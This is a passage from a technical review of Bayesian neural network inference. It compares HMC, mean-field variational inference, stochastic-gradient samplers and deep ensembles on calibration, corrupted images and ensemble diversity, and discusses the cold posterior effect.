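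The comparison also covered two samplers that use small batches of data. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to ordinary training steps, so the weights keep moving instead of settling. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds momentum, and its cyclical version repeatedly raises and lowers the step size. Both omit the accept-or-reject step, and noise from the small batches distorts the distribution they sample. The deep ensemble averaged the predictions of 50 separately trained networks.

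| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain (against the other two) | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field VI | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |

Mean-field VI matched HMC more closely than a single network did, but less closely than the other methods that average several networks. According to the paper's text, the ensemble was closer to HMC than SGLD was on total variation, but the paper's figures show the ensemble slightly behind.

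The gap in accuracy understates how much VI's predictions differ from HMC's. VI was only about three percentage points less accurate, but it chose a different class on 11 per cent of the images. Many of these disagreements must either be on images that both methods got wrong, or cancel out because each method was right on some images that the other got wrong.

The HMC reference is imperfect, which limits what these scores can establish. Average total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so if the HMC predictions are 0.074 away from the exact ones, VI is at least 0.062 away. VI's error would then be real, but the ensemble's lead over VI is only 0.021, so the true order could be different. The 720 samples together are probably closer to the exact predictions than one chain is to the other two, unless all three chains missed the same regions of the posterior.

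We can also infer very little about the distribution over functions from the scores. If HMC were exact, a total variation of 0.136 would imply a function error of at least 0.037 nats by Pinsker's inequality, but the actual error could be thousands of times larger.

### Better calibrated than the reference

VI was among the best-calibrated methods, although its predictions were far from HMC's. HMC was underconfident on CIFAR-10, meaning that it was right more often than its confidence implied. SGLD, whose confidence was distributed more like HMC's, was also underconfident. VI and the deep ensemble were more confident than HMC, which made them better calibrated, but a single trained network was very overconfident. VI was also particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100.

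Exact inference guarantees calibration only on average over datasets generated by the model's own prior and likelihood, and CIFAR-10's labels did not come from a network with random Gaussian weights. VI's extra confidence happened to compensate for this mismatch. Its lower accuracy also helped, because an underconfident classifier becomes better calibrated if it makes more mistakes at the same confidence.

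HMC's advantage in accuracy comes from averaging networks that disagree. For some test images, the predicted probability of the correct label varied between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sample to the next. Averaging these overconfident networks gave predictions that were not overconfident. When the researchers plotted the posterior density on a plane through three samples from a single chain, the samples appeared to lie on separate peaks. A Gaussian around one trained network is likely to miss some of this variety.

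### Corrupted images reverse the ranking

The researchers then tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains copies of the test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of intensity. No method used such images in training. The table gives averages over all kinds and levels.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, corrupted images |
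|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% | 86.00% (between chains) |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80% | 77.99% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 76.99% | 79.29% |
| Mean-field VI | 86.45% | 75.40% | 75.47% |
| Single trained network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 72.01% |

Averaged over the corrupted images, HMC's accuracy fell by 18.7 points and VI's by 11.1, so VI went from 3.2 points behind to 4.5 points ahead. HMC did no better than a single network on these images, although it had been six points better on clean ones. Some corruptions hurt HMC more than the average suggests. With the strongest pixelation, it was right on 44 per cent of images, compared with 69 per cent for a single network.

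HMC's confidence was still useful for recognising images from outside the training classes. When the researchers mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, HMC separated the two sets slightly better than the deep ensemble (0.881 against 0.853, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On CIFAR-10-C, HMC failed on images whose correct class had not changed.

### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

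*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains the reversal by looking at weights that have no effect on the training data. The simplest example uses images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black (value zero). A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its exact posterior is the same as its prior, and every sampled network has a random weight there. Adding noise to a test image makes the corner pixels non-zero, and the random weights pass this noise into the network.

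Ordinary training with weight decay avoids the problem. The training data has no effect on such a weight, so weight decay drives it to zero and the network ignores the pixel.

The effect of the random weights remains after averaging because a ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative. In a model that is linear in its weights, positive and negative draws would cancel in the mean prediction, leaving only extra variance. With a ReLU unit, if a corner pixel has the value c, its weight has a standard normal distribution and the unit's other inputs sum to zero, the average output is about 0.4c instead of zero. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, for a large enough c, the class chosen by almost any sampled ReLU network depends on its random weights and not on the rest of the image.

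The argument extends beyond constant pixels. If some weighted sum of the input pixels has the same value for every training image, the matching combination of a hidden unit's weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, the condition applies to small patches instead of whole images. Real data satisfy it only approximately, but in directions where the digits hardly varied, the sampled first-layer weights still had almost exactly their prior distribution, while ordinary training had set them close to zero. Noise added only in those directions badly damaged HMC's accuracy and barely affected the trained network. With noise in the directions where the digits varied most, HMC and the trained network were similarly robust.

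The exact posterior's behavior follows from Bayes' rule, as it did in the linear regression of Kurle and colleagues at the input unlike the training data. The image classifier's independent Gaussian prior allows corner pixels to matter, although people know that specks in the corner do not change a digit.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore tried a first-layer prior whose variance in each direction depends on how much the training inputs vary in that direction. This prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions and helped most with noise, but HMC remained worse than a single trained network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

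Noise fits this explanation best because it adds variation in every direction. The explanation is also consistent with the results for shifted images, since shifting an image leaves its small patches unchanged and convolutional networks sampled with HMC performed well on shifted images. Blur fits less obviously, because it hurt the residual network badly even though smoothing an image should add little variation in directions where the training images had none. The direct evidence also comes from networks smaller than ResNet-20-FRN, although they were vulnerable to a similar set of corruptions.

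Poor convergence is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the result about undetermined weights holds for the exact posterior. A better sampler would still draw those weights from the prior. Sharma and colleagues found related behaviour in small regression networks, where HMC is easier to run. When they held out the middle tenth of the data, sampling more of the weights first improved the predictions and then made them worse.

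### Why mean-field VI escapes most of the damage

Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image. The data then constrain the sum of their weights into a hidden unit, w₁ + w₂, but not the difference, w₁ − w₂. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data constrain the sum with a precision of 99, the difference keeps its prior variance of 2 under the exact posterior. The mean-field optimum sets each weight's variance to 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, so the difference has a variance of only 0.02. If corruption makes the two pixels unequal, the standard deviation of the effect on the hidden unit is ten times smaller under VI than under the exact posterior.

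The same error made VI overconfident about unfamiliar inputs in the linear regression and in the gap between two clusters. Here it improves accuracy, because it suppresses the response to changes that have nothing to do with the class. A Gaussian with all correlations, which did better in the gap, could match the prior along w₁ − w₂, so it would have the same problem as HMC.

Mean-field VI has no such protection against pixels that are always zero. Each of these affects its own weights only, so an independent Gaussian can match the prior exactly, and maximising the ELBO would make it do so. Handwritten digits contain both kinds of redundancy, and the accuracies of a fully connected network trained on them are consistent with partial protection:

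| Test images | Single trained network | Mean-field VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

VI outperformed HMC by a wide margin on noise, brightness and stripes, but only barely on blur and scale. It did worse than the single network on noise, blur and scale, so it was more robust than HMC but not more robust in general.

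### The starting point, and other networks

Starting VI from a trained network probably helped it by making a failed run less likely. But it also placed the means near a solution where weight decay had already shrunk weights close to zero if the data did not determine them. Some of VI's robustness to corruption, and some of its extra confidence, could therefore come from the trained network rather than from maximising the ELBO. The study did not include a run from random starting values, which would have separated these effects. Its results describe VI as a careful practitioner would use it, and a different start might have given results closer to HMC or further from it.

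The researchers also ran HMC on CIFAR-100, on film reviews with a recurrent network, and on five small regression datasets. In both classification tasks, HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the methods. But they measured agreement and total variation only for ResNet-20-FRN on CIFAR-10, so the finding that VI is further from HMC than an ensemble is depends on one network, one dataset of small images and one variational algorithm.

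How closely an approximation matches HMC depends on the algorithm. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) compared newer methods against the same HMC samples and found that iVON, an algorithm for mean-field VI, was closer to HMC than a deep ensemble was. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout were also closer, and these two stayed closer on corrupted images. The best matches came from averaging several such approximations. Any flaws in the HMC samples also affect this study, but they could explain the result only if they favoured the newer methods.

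A NeurIPS 2021 competition ranked methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) reports that the winner was an ensemble of mean-field solutions trained with an early version of the paper's algorithm. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.7 per cent agreement, against 77.8 per cent for an entry based on SWAG. It also had the best score on small regression data, but was slightly behind the SWAG entry on medical images, with 88.4 per cent against 89.0. These results extend the evidence to other data, but they are for an ensemble of variational solutions, whereas the HMC study tested a single Gaussian.

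A larger network also changes how VI compares with ordinary training. In the HMC study, VI was three percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. Sharma and colleagues used a much bigger residual network on CIFAR-10, with settings tuned by earlier researchers, and VI was less accurate than ordinary training (94.7 against 95.6 per cent) and had a worse NLL (0.214 against 0.187). Restricting the distributions to the output layer and the last block of layers gave the best NLL, 0.168. Without exact predictions for that network, nobody can tell whether the restricted version is closer to the posterior or only predicts better.

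### Sampling at larger scale

Later work has greatly reduced the computation that sampling needs by relaxing the requirements that made the HMC run so demanding. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) replaced a few long chains with many short ones, each started from a separately trained network. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) kept this design but changed the sampler and dropped the accept-or-reject correction, which forces the step size to shrink as the number of weights grows. Without the correction, the samples have a small bias, which the method controls by monitoring how much the energy changes at each step. Each chain needs 120,000 gradients over the training data, fewer than HMC used for two samples of ResNet-20-FRN. On networks of up to about 106,000 weights, the method generally matched or improved on the deep ensemble that supplied its starting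 points. On a clothing-image classifier with 61,706 weights, accuracy rose from 91.8 to 92.5 per cent, and the average test log-likelihood from −0.227 to −0.216.

In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) then replaced full gradients with gradients from small batches. They prove that this shifts the sampled distribution away from the posterior whenever the gradient noise is stronger in some directions than others, as it usually is. Rescaling each weight by its estimated noise reduces the shift but does not remove it. On three small regression tasks, the rescaled sampler nearly matched the full-gradient version when both made the same number of passes over the data.

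Later experiments applied the method to two image classifiers, with 11 million and 22 million weights, and to a small language model. The table compares it with deep ensembles on the two classifiers, the second of which was trained on ten classes of ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Average test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 90.0% | −0.303 |
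| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | New sampler | 91.4% | −0.260 |
| Vision transformer, ten ImageNet classes | Deep ensemble | 76.9% | −0.986 |
| Vision transformer, ten ImageNet classes | New sampler | 77.3% | −0.771 |

An older sampler, a cyclical form of SGLD, did just as well on CIFAR-10, so the gain over the ensemble does not depend on the new algorithm.

These results weaken the practical case for VI, which has relied on sampling taking too much computation. They do not show how far VI is from the exact posterior in large networks, because all the scores compare predictions with true labels. On CIFAR-10, a method could improve on such scores while its predictions moved away from HMC's, as VI's did on calibration and on corrupted images. The chains are also short and start from trained networks, so they may stay close to solutions shaped by weight decay. If so, they would share VI's protection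 against corrupted images and, like VI, would be weak evidence of how the exact posterior behaves on them.

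## Deep ensembles: a few points in weight space that predict well

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of K networks that have the same architecture and are trained in the ordinary way on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and usually sees the examples in a different random order. In the HMC study, a deep ensemble came closer to the reference predictions than mean-field VI did, although an ensemble is not designed to describe the weight posterior.

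### An infinite weight error

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write this average as a posterior predictive under the weight distribution

q(w) = [ δ(w − w₁) + … + δ(w − w_K) ] / K

Here δ(w − w_k) is a point mass, which puts all its probability on the single setting w_k. Training with weight decay moves each w_k towards a local peak of the posterior density.

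An ensemble puts all its probability on a few points in weight space, so its KL divergence to the weight posterior is infinite. Suppose each point is replaced with a narrow Gaussian that has standard deviation s for every weight. Each time s halves, E_q[log q(w)] grows by log 2 nats per weight, or about 693,000 nats for a network of a million weights, while the average log posterior density approaches a finite value. As s goes to zero, the Gaussians become point masses and the KL divergence goes to infinity. The ensemble's ELBO is therefore minus infinity, which is worse than the ELBO from using the prior as the approximation.

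The function error is infinite too, because the exact posterior spreads its probability over a continuum of functions and gives none of them a positive probability, whereas the ensemble gives 1/K to each of its K functions. The error becomes finite only when we compare predictions. For one image, the ensemble and the exact posterior each produce class probabilities, and these can be close. The bounds that link weight error to prediction error guarantee nothing here, so only experiments can establish how well an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average.

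### Why a new solution may help more than a better description of an old one

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, judge samples by their effect on predictions more than by how well they represent the distribution over weights. Any method that predicts by sampling averages over a finite set of points, so its predictions depend on where it puts them. Mean-field VI in the HMC study predicted with 50 sampled networks, so its predictions came from point masses, as a deep ensemble's do.

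Two weight settings that compute nearly the same function make nearly the same predictions, so including both in the Bayesian average is largely redundant. Wilson and Izmailov argue that predictions change little within a basin, the region of low loss around one solution, and a lot between basins. If so, adding a network from a new basin should improve the average more than adding another sample from a basin already covered.

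A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If each of K networks makes errors with variance v, and the errors of any two networks have correlation r, the variance of their average is

v · ( r + (1 − r)/K )

Averaging ten networks reduces the variance by 9 per cent when r = 0.9 and by 63 per cent when r = 0.3.

Wilson and Izmailov tested the idea on a small regression problem with separate clusters of data, where 200 HMC chains gave nearly exact predictions. An ensemble of 50 networks became less certain between the clusters, much as HMC did, and its predictions quickly got closer to HMC's as the ensemble grew. Mean-field VI was extremely overconfident between the clusters, and drawing more samples from it barely brought its predictions closer to HMC's.

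This comparison changes two things, because the variational approximation covers only one basin and also makes the weights independent. In Foong and colleagues' two-cluster experiment, a single Gaussian that included all correlations between weights became less certain in the gap between the clusters. The missing correlations may therefore account for much of the failure that Wilson and Izmailov attribute to covering one basin.

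### How much predictions differ within and between modes

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured the differences between networks directly. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent, and repeated some experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used "mode" to mean a distinct function, so relabelled copies of a network count as one mode.

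They generated neighbours of each trained network by moving in random directions, by applying dropout, and by sampling from a diagonal or a low-rank Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last stretch of training. They compared these neighbours with networks trained from other random starts. They mainly measured the share of images on which two networks predicted different classes, divided by the error rate because less accurate networks have more room to disagree.

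If two networks are each right on 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 19 per cent of the images, which is the upper limit. Randomly changing one network's answers until its accuracy drops from 90 to 89 per cent changes only 1.1 per cent of them, which is the lower limit. Independently trained networks stayed below the upper limit, but at a given accuracy they disagreed more than any neighbours did. The difference was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

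Fort and colleagues also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used each method to draw five networks and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, which is zero when all five give the same probabilities.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
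| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 |

The separately trained networks differed from one another about 11 times as much as the samples from the diagonal Gaussian did. Averaging five nearly identical predictions can't reduce overconfidence, so Fort and colleagues see the larger differences as an explanation for the ensembles' advantage on unfamiliar data.

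The diagonal Gaussian has the same form as the one in mean-field VI, but Fort and colleagues set its widths from how much the weights moved late in training, not by maximising the ELBO. A variational fit could be wider and give more varied predictions. The experiment also gives little evidence about the exact posterior near one solution. In the HMC study, samples from a single chain disagreed sharply on some images, even though the chain never restarted from random weights. Fort and colleagues did test one sampler, the cyclical form of SGHMC, and its networks were diverse, but less so than those of an ensemble.

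Not every ensemble method produces such variety. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the example of BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights and compute nearly identical functions.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov describe deep ensembles as a form of Bayesian model averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis is correct and averages only because the data have not yet identified it, so the average converges on a single hypothesis as data accumulate. Some ensemble methods instead combine models into a richer one, however much data they have. Deep ensembles retrain the same architecture, so Wilson and Izmailov expect them to converge on a single hypothesis as the posterior concentrates. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) makes the same argument.

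Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, reject the description. They begin with an objective that covers both kinds of method:

L(Q) = E_Q [ loss(w) ] + λ · D(Q, P)

Q is any distribution over weights, P is a reference distribution such as the prior, and D measures the difference between them. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood on the training data, D is the KL divergence, and λ = 1, the exact posterior minimises L. Restricting Q to Gaussians then gives standard VI. When λ = 0, the penalty disappears, and gradient descent on L over all distributions amounts to training many networks separately from random starts. An ensemble does this with K networks.

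Wild and colleagues prove that, if the loss has a countable set of local minima, each network reaches a given minimum with a probability equal to the chance that its starting point lies in that minimum's region of attraction. The depth of the minimum has no effect. If 70 per cent of random starts lead to minimum A and 30 per cent to minimum B, a large ensemble gives A 70 per cent of its probability. But if the training data are e⁵ times more probable under B, the exact posterior gives A less than 1 per cent, assuming a flat prior and equally wide minima. The theorem does not cover the continuous families of minima found in real networks, but Wild and colleagues maintain that the ensemble still depends on the starting distribution there. They conclude that an ensemble is not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

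The one exception is a correctly specified ReLU network without surplus units. With unlimited data, its posterior shrinks onto relabelled copies of one network, and Rügamer points out that the limiting distribution of an ensemble has the same form. But a single network would then predict just as well as the ensemble.

Wild and colleagues also tried to improve on ensembles. One version adds a prior term and random noise to each network's training, so the networks converge to the exact posterior if training runs for long enough. Another version adds a force that pushes the networks apart. Across eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the best average NLL on three, the noisy version on three and the repulsive version on two.

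They attribute the lack of a clear winner to the small number of networks. In a toy problem with 2,000 local minima and 20 networks, all three methods started from the same points and ended in the same minima, and 16 of the networks shared their minimum with no other network. Noise moves a network around within its minimum but rarely out of it. So the theoretical objection to ensembles is correct, but the proposed corrections have little effect when a handful of networks must represent thousands of minima. The corrections would matter more if weighting all the networks equally gave poor solutions too much influence. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by choosing the weight of each network to maximise the ensemble's performance on held-out CIFAR images, and the best weights were almost exactly equal. Their networks were trained the same way and probably performed about equally well, so there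 was little reason to favour one over another.

### Relabelled copies or different functions?

Separate training runs can end at the same network with its hidden units relabelled, and averaging the predictions of such copies would gain nothing. Laurent and colleagues found such copies when they trained a network with two hidden units 10,000 times on simple data. In the larger networks that Fort and colleagues trained, the ensemble members chose different classes for many images, so they cannot all be copies.

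Two solutions that aren't copies of each other can still be closely related. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* tests whether reordering the hidden units allows a path from one variational solution to another that doesn't pass through bad predictions. The path interpolates linearly between the means and standard deviations of two mean-field Gaussians. The researchers scored the averaged predictions at 25 points along the path and defined the barrier as the most that the loss rises above a straight line between the two endpoint losses. They rejected a mixture of the two Gaussians as a path because it only changes the proportion of each solution and would hide any barrier.

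Before interpolating, they reordered the second network's units to minimise the squared differences between the two networks' means and standard deviations. Finding the best ordering for all layers together is intractable, so they solved one layer at a time with the others fixed and repeated until nothing changed.

Without reordering the units, performance dropped sharply along every path between variational solutions. Reordering eliminated the drop for fully connected networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and nearly eliminated it for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Widening the networks reduced the drop further. The researchers conjecture that once the units are in matching order, all variational solutions are linearly connected, with no such drop between them.

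Two solutions separated by only a low loss barrier can still be different functions. For example, if the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained only on inputs with x₁ = x₂ and an output equal to x₁, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, as does every point on the line between them. But at the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. Fort and colleagues built curved paths of nearly constant accuracy between separately trained image classifiers and found that the predictions changed substantially along them.

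*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) notes that two networks are considered to be in the same basin if a straight low-loss path joins them, and that researchers usually regard this as bad for an ensemble's diversity. The linear example shows that networks in one basin can still make different predictions, so the number of basins is a rough guide to how many different functions an ensemble contains.

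### Halfway between two variational solutions

Very wide networks that each have a single setting of the weights can be connected without reordering. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, asked whether this also holds for variational networks. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 1, 8, 16 and 32 times its normal width, with six mean-field approximations per width, and interpolated between three pairs. At each point they evaluated the network at the mean weights and the average prediction of 128 sampled networks. They fitted a temperature before measuring the loss so that an error in overall confidence would not count as a barrier.

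Widening the networks lowered the barrier for the mean network, but the barrier for the averaged predictions stayed large. At 16 and 32 times the normal width, the drop in accuracy from the mean network to the averaged predictions was about 54 percentage points larger at the midpoint than at the ends.

The explanation comes from what one layer does to its input. Let h be the input, M the matrix of mean weights and ε the random deviation of the sampled weights. The output is Mh + εh, a signal plus noise. Ryum and Kang compare the energies of the two parts, meaning their sums of squares. An idealised calculation for the midpoint between networks a and b goes as follows:

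1. In very wide networks, the midpoint input is roughly proportional to h_a + h_b, the sum of the two networks' own inputs. If these are unrelated and each has energy H, the midpoint input has energy 2c²H, where c is the constant of proportionality.
2. The mean weights at the midpoint are (M_a + M_b)/2. Each network's weights barely respond to the other's input, so M_a h_b and M_b h_a are close to zero, and the signal is c(M_a h_a + M_b h_b)/2.
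3. If the two remaining terms are unrelated and each has energy Z, the signal has energy c²Z/2. The layer's gain, or output energy per unit of input energy, is then Z/(4H), a quarter of its value at the ends.
4. The standard deviations of the weights hardly change along the path, so the noise energy per unit of input energy stays the same. Relative to the signal, the noise energy is four times larger.

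The median increase in relative noise energy across 20 hidden layers and three pairs was 2.75 at normal width, then 3.72, 3.94 and 3.81 at the larger widths. Because energy is squared, the noise itself is about twice as large relative to the signal. Averaging two unrelated outputs halves the gain at every width. The gain drops further because each weight matrix responds to only part of the midpoint input, by a factor of 1.44 at normal width and about 1.9 at the largest widths.

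The mean network still predicts well despite the loss of gain because, in the idealised case, its output is a scaled-down sum of the two networks' outputs. Correcting the scale with the temperature makes it behave much like an ensemble of the two. There is no similar correction for the noise in the sampled networks.

To test the explanation, Ryum and Kang doubled the standard deviations at the ends of the path, which also multiplies the noise energy by four. At 32 times the normal width, this reduced accuracy about as much as sampling did at the midpoint. At 16 times the normal width, accuracy still fell about 15 points more at the midpoint, so noise in individual layers does not explain the whole drop.

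The calculation suggests the remedy. Ryum and Kang keep the interpolated means but multiply every standard deviation by

c(t) = 1 − 2t(1 − t)

where t runs from 0 at one solution to 1 at the other. The multiplier is 1 at both ends and 1/2 at the midpoint, where it cuts the noise energy by the required factor of four. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the relative noise then never exceeds its level at the ends. In the experiments the barrier without temperature fitting fell from 1.66 to 0.90 nats at 16 times the width, and from 1.59 to 0.72 at 32 times. With temperature fitting, the rescaling removed most of the barrier, though the averaged predictions were still worse than those of the mean network.

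The variational solutions in this experiment had learned almost nothing from the data about how uncertain each weight should be. In control runs at 16 times the width, updates from the KL term alone produced nearly the same standard deviations as full training. Properly fitted standard deviations might shrink where noise does the most damage, and Ryum and Kang leave that case open. Their result is still a reason not to merge two variational networks by averaging their means and standard deviations. Averaging the two networks' predictions, as an ensemble does, avoids the noisy region between them.

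### Giving each member some width

An ensemble includes several solutions but only one point from each, whereas a Gaussian approximation describes the region around a single solution. Wilson and Izmailov combined the two in MultiSWAG, which trains several networks separately, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, and averages predictions over samples from all of them. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a lower NLL than an ensemble when there were few networks, and on severely blurred images it kept this advantage with many. Fort and colleagues also found that sampling around each member added to the benefit of an ensemble.

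Jordahn and colleagues ran a larger test, with bigger ensembles, on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a small language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), and a network that predicts a property of molecules (QM9). For each task and architecture, they trained 30 networks from different random starts and drew 30 random ensembles of each size (2, 5, 10 and 20 members). They put a distribution around every member using either SWAG, a Laplace approximation of the last layer only, or the same Laplace approximation reshaped by a flexible transformation. They averaged predictions over 200 samples.

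They also trained networks with the mean-field algorithm IVON. It trains from scratch, so its results mix the effects of local uncertainty and different training. The table gives the average test log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 (higher is better).

| Members | Plain networks | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace | Mean-field VI (IVON) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.997 | −0.953 |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.863 | −0.884 | −0.865 |
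| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | −0.813 | −0.814 |
| 10 | −0.770 | −0.782 | −0.792 | −0.795 |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.779 | −0.785 |

Adding local uncertainty improved a single network but worsened ensembles with as few as five members. The smaller of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers also showed this pattern: SWAG raised the log-likelihood of one network from −0.222 to −0.180 but lowered that of a 20-member ensemble from −0.139 to −0.143. On the molecule task, however, some of the combined methods stayed slightly ahead of the plain ensemble. Dropout also kept its advantage on the molecule and sentiment tasks, which Jordahn and colleagues suspect came from better regularisation during training.

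Any two ensembles of 20 drawn from the same 30 networks share at least ten members, so the reported standard errors for the largest ensembles are too small. But the post-hoc methods all start from those 30 networks, so the comparison between them is fairer than the error bars suggest.

Jordahn and colleagues found that drawing more than 200 samples did not help. When they shrank the distributions around the members of the CIFAR ensembles, the log-likelihood nearly always improved, so the added width itself was lowering it. Even SWAG's gains seem to come partly from its centre, an average of weights from late in training. On CIFAR-100, 20-member ensembles that used only the centres scored −0.754, compared with −0.772 for the full SWAG ensemble.

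Tuning each member's uncertainty separately is one likely cause of the ensemble's underconfidence, because averaging calibrated models can produce an underconfident one. Suppose two calibrated forecasters use independent evidence about a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, and each gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. Combining their evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94, but averaging their forecasts gives 0.8.

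The calibration errors on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. The ECE of plain networks fell from 0.066 for one network to 0.019 for two, then rose to 0.049 for 20, as it would if averaging first corrected overconfidence and then made the predictions underconfident. With SWAG, the ECE started at 0.020 and reached 0.079. ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The log-likelihood of both kinds of ensemble kept improving as members were added, so the extra averaging was still worthwhile.

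Results on unfamiliar data were more favourable to local uncertainty. Jordahn and colleagues tested how well each model's uncertainty could be used to separate its usual test data from data from another source, such as house numbers for the CIFAR classifiers. The combined methods beat plain ensembles at every size, but only by a very small margin with ten or more members. The best method varied by task.

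Plain ensembles also make better use of memory. A SWAG Gaussian needs as much memory as a full set of weights for each direction of variation it stores. Most of the experiments stored 100 directions, so one Gaussian took up about as much memory as 100 plain networks. Jordahn and colleagues therefore recommend training more networks unless memory limits the user to a few. In that case, they recommend adding local uncertainty, preferably to the last layer only.

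## Sharpened variational posteriors, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet and language models

Jordahn and colleagues improved their ensembles by narrowing the distribution around each member. Many researchers do something similar when they train a variational network. They shrink the KL term, sometimes by a very large factor as Laurent and colleagues did, because the standard ELBO gives worse predictions. The debate about this practice began when some researchers suspected that the exact posterior also predicts badly.

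### Temperature and the cold posterior effect

The posterior at temperature T is

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, which has narrower peaks in the same places. If the posterior is Gaussian, cooling keeps the mean and multiplies every variance by T. As T approaches zero, the distribution collapses onto its highest peak. A related scheme, tempering, raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T. This counts every training example 1/T times and is equivalent to multiplying the KL term of the ELBO by T.

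Bayesian theory gives no reason to choose a temperature other than 1 if the prior and the likelihood are right and inference is exact. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), however, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues used careful Markov chain sampling on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and found that the averaged predictions at T = 1 were systematically worse than those of a single network from ordinary training. Temperatures far below 1 improved the averaged predictions significantly. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect, and asked what anyone gains by approximating a poor posterior more accurately.

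### Augmented images, curated labels and the prior

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used long HMC runs and found instead that cold posteriors were unnecessary for near-optimal performance and could even harm it, and that the cold posterior effect was largely an artefact of data augmentation. Augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped ones. The HMC runs did not use it, and they beat a single trained network without cooling. Augmentation can plausibly create a need for cooling because the network learns from many versions of each image, but each image still counts only once in the likelihood.

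That cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when Nabarro and colleagues (2022) gave augmentation a principled Bayesian treatment. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) report this in their survey of the dispute in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*.

Other researchers, including Aitchison (2021) and Kapoor and colleagues (2022), blame the likelihood. The usual likelihood for a classifier treats each label as one random draw, but people have filtered and cleaned the standard image datasets. Suppose the curators keep a photograph only if three independent labellers agree on it. If a network gives "cat" a probability of p for one labeller, the probability that all three choose "cat" is p³. The log-likelihood is then three times the usual one, which is the same as tempering with T = 1/3. Each photograph labelled "cat" should favour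 a network with p = 0.9 over one with p = 0.6 by about 3.4 to 1, but under the usual likelihood the ratio is only 1.5 to 1.

On this account, the correct posterior is the tempered one, not the one at T = 1. This fits the finding that HMC was underconfident on CIFAR-10 at T = 1. But a temperature of 0.01 would require a hundred labellers to agree on each label, so curation alone cannot justify extreme cooling.

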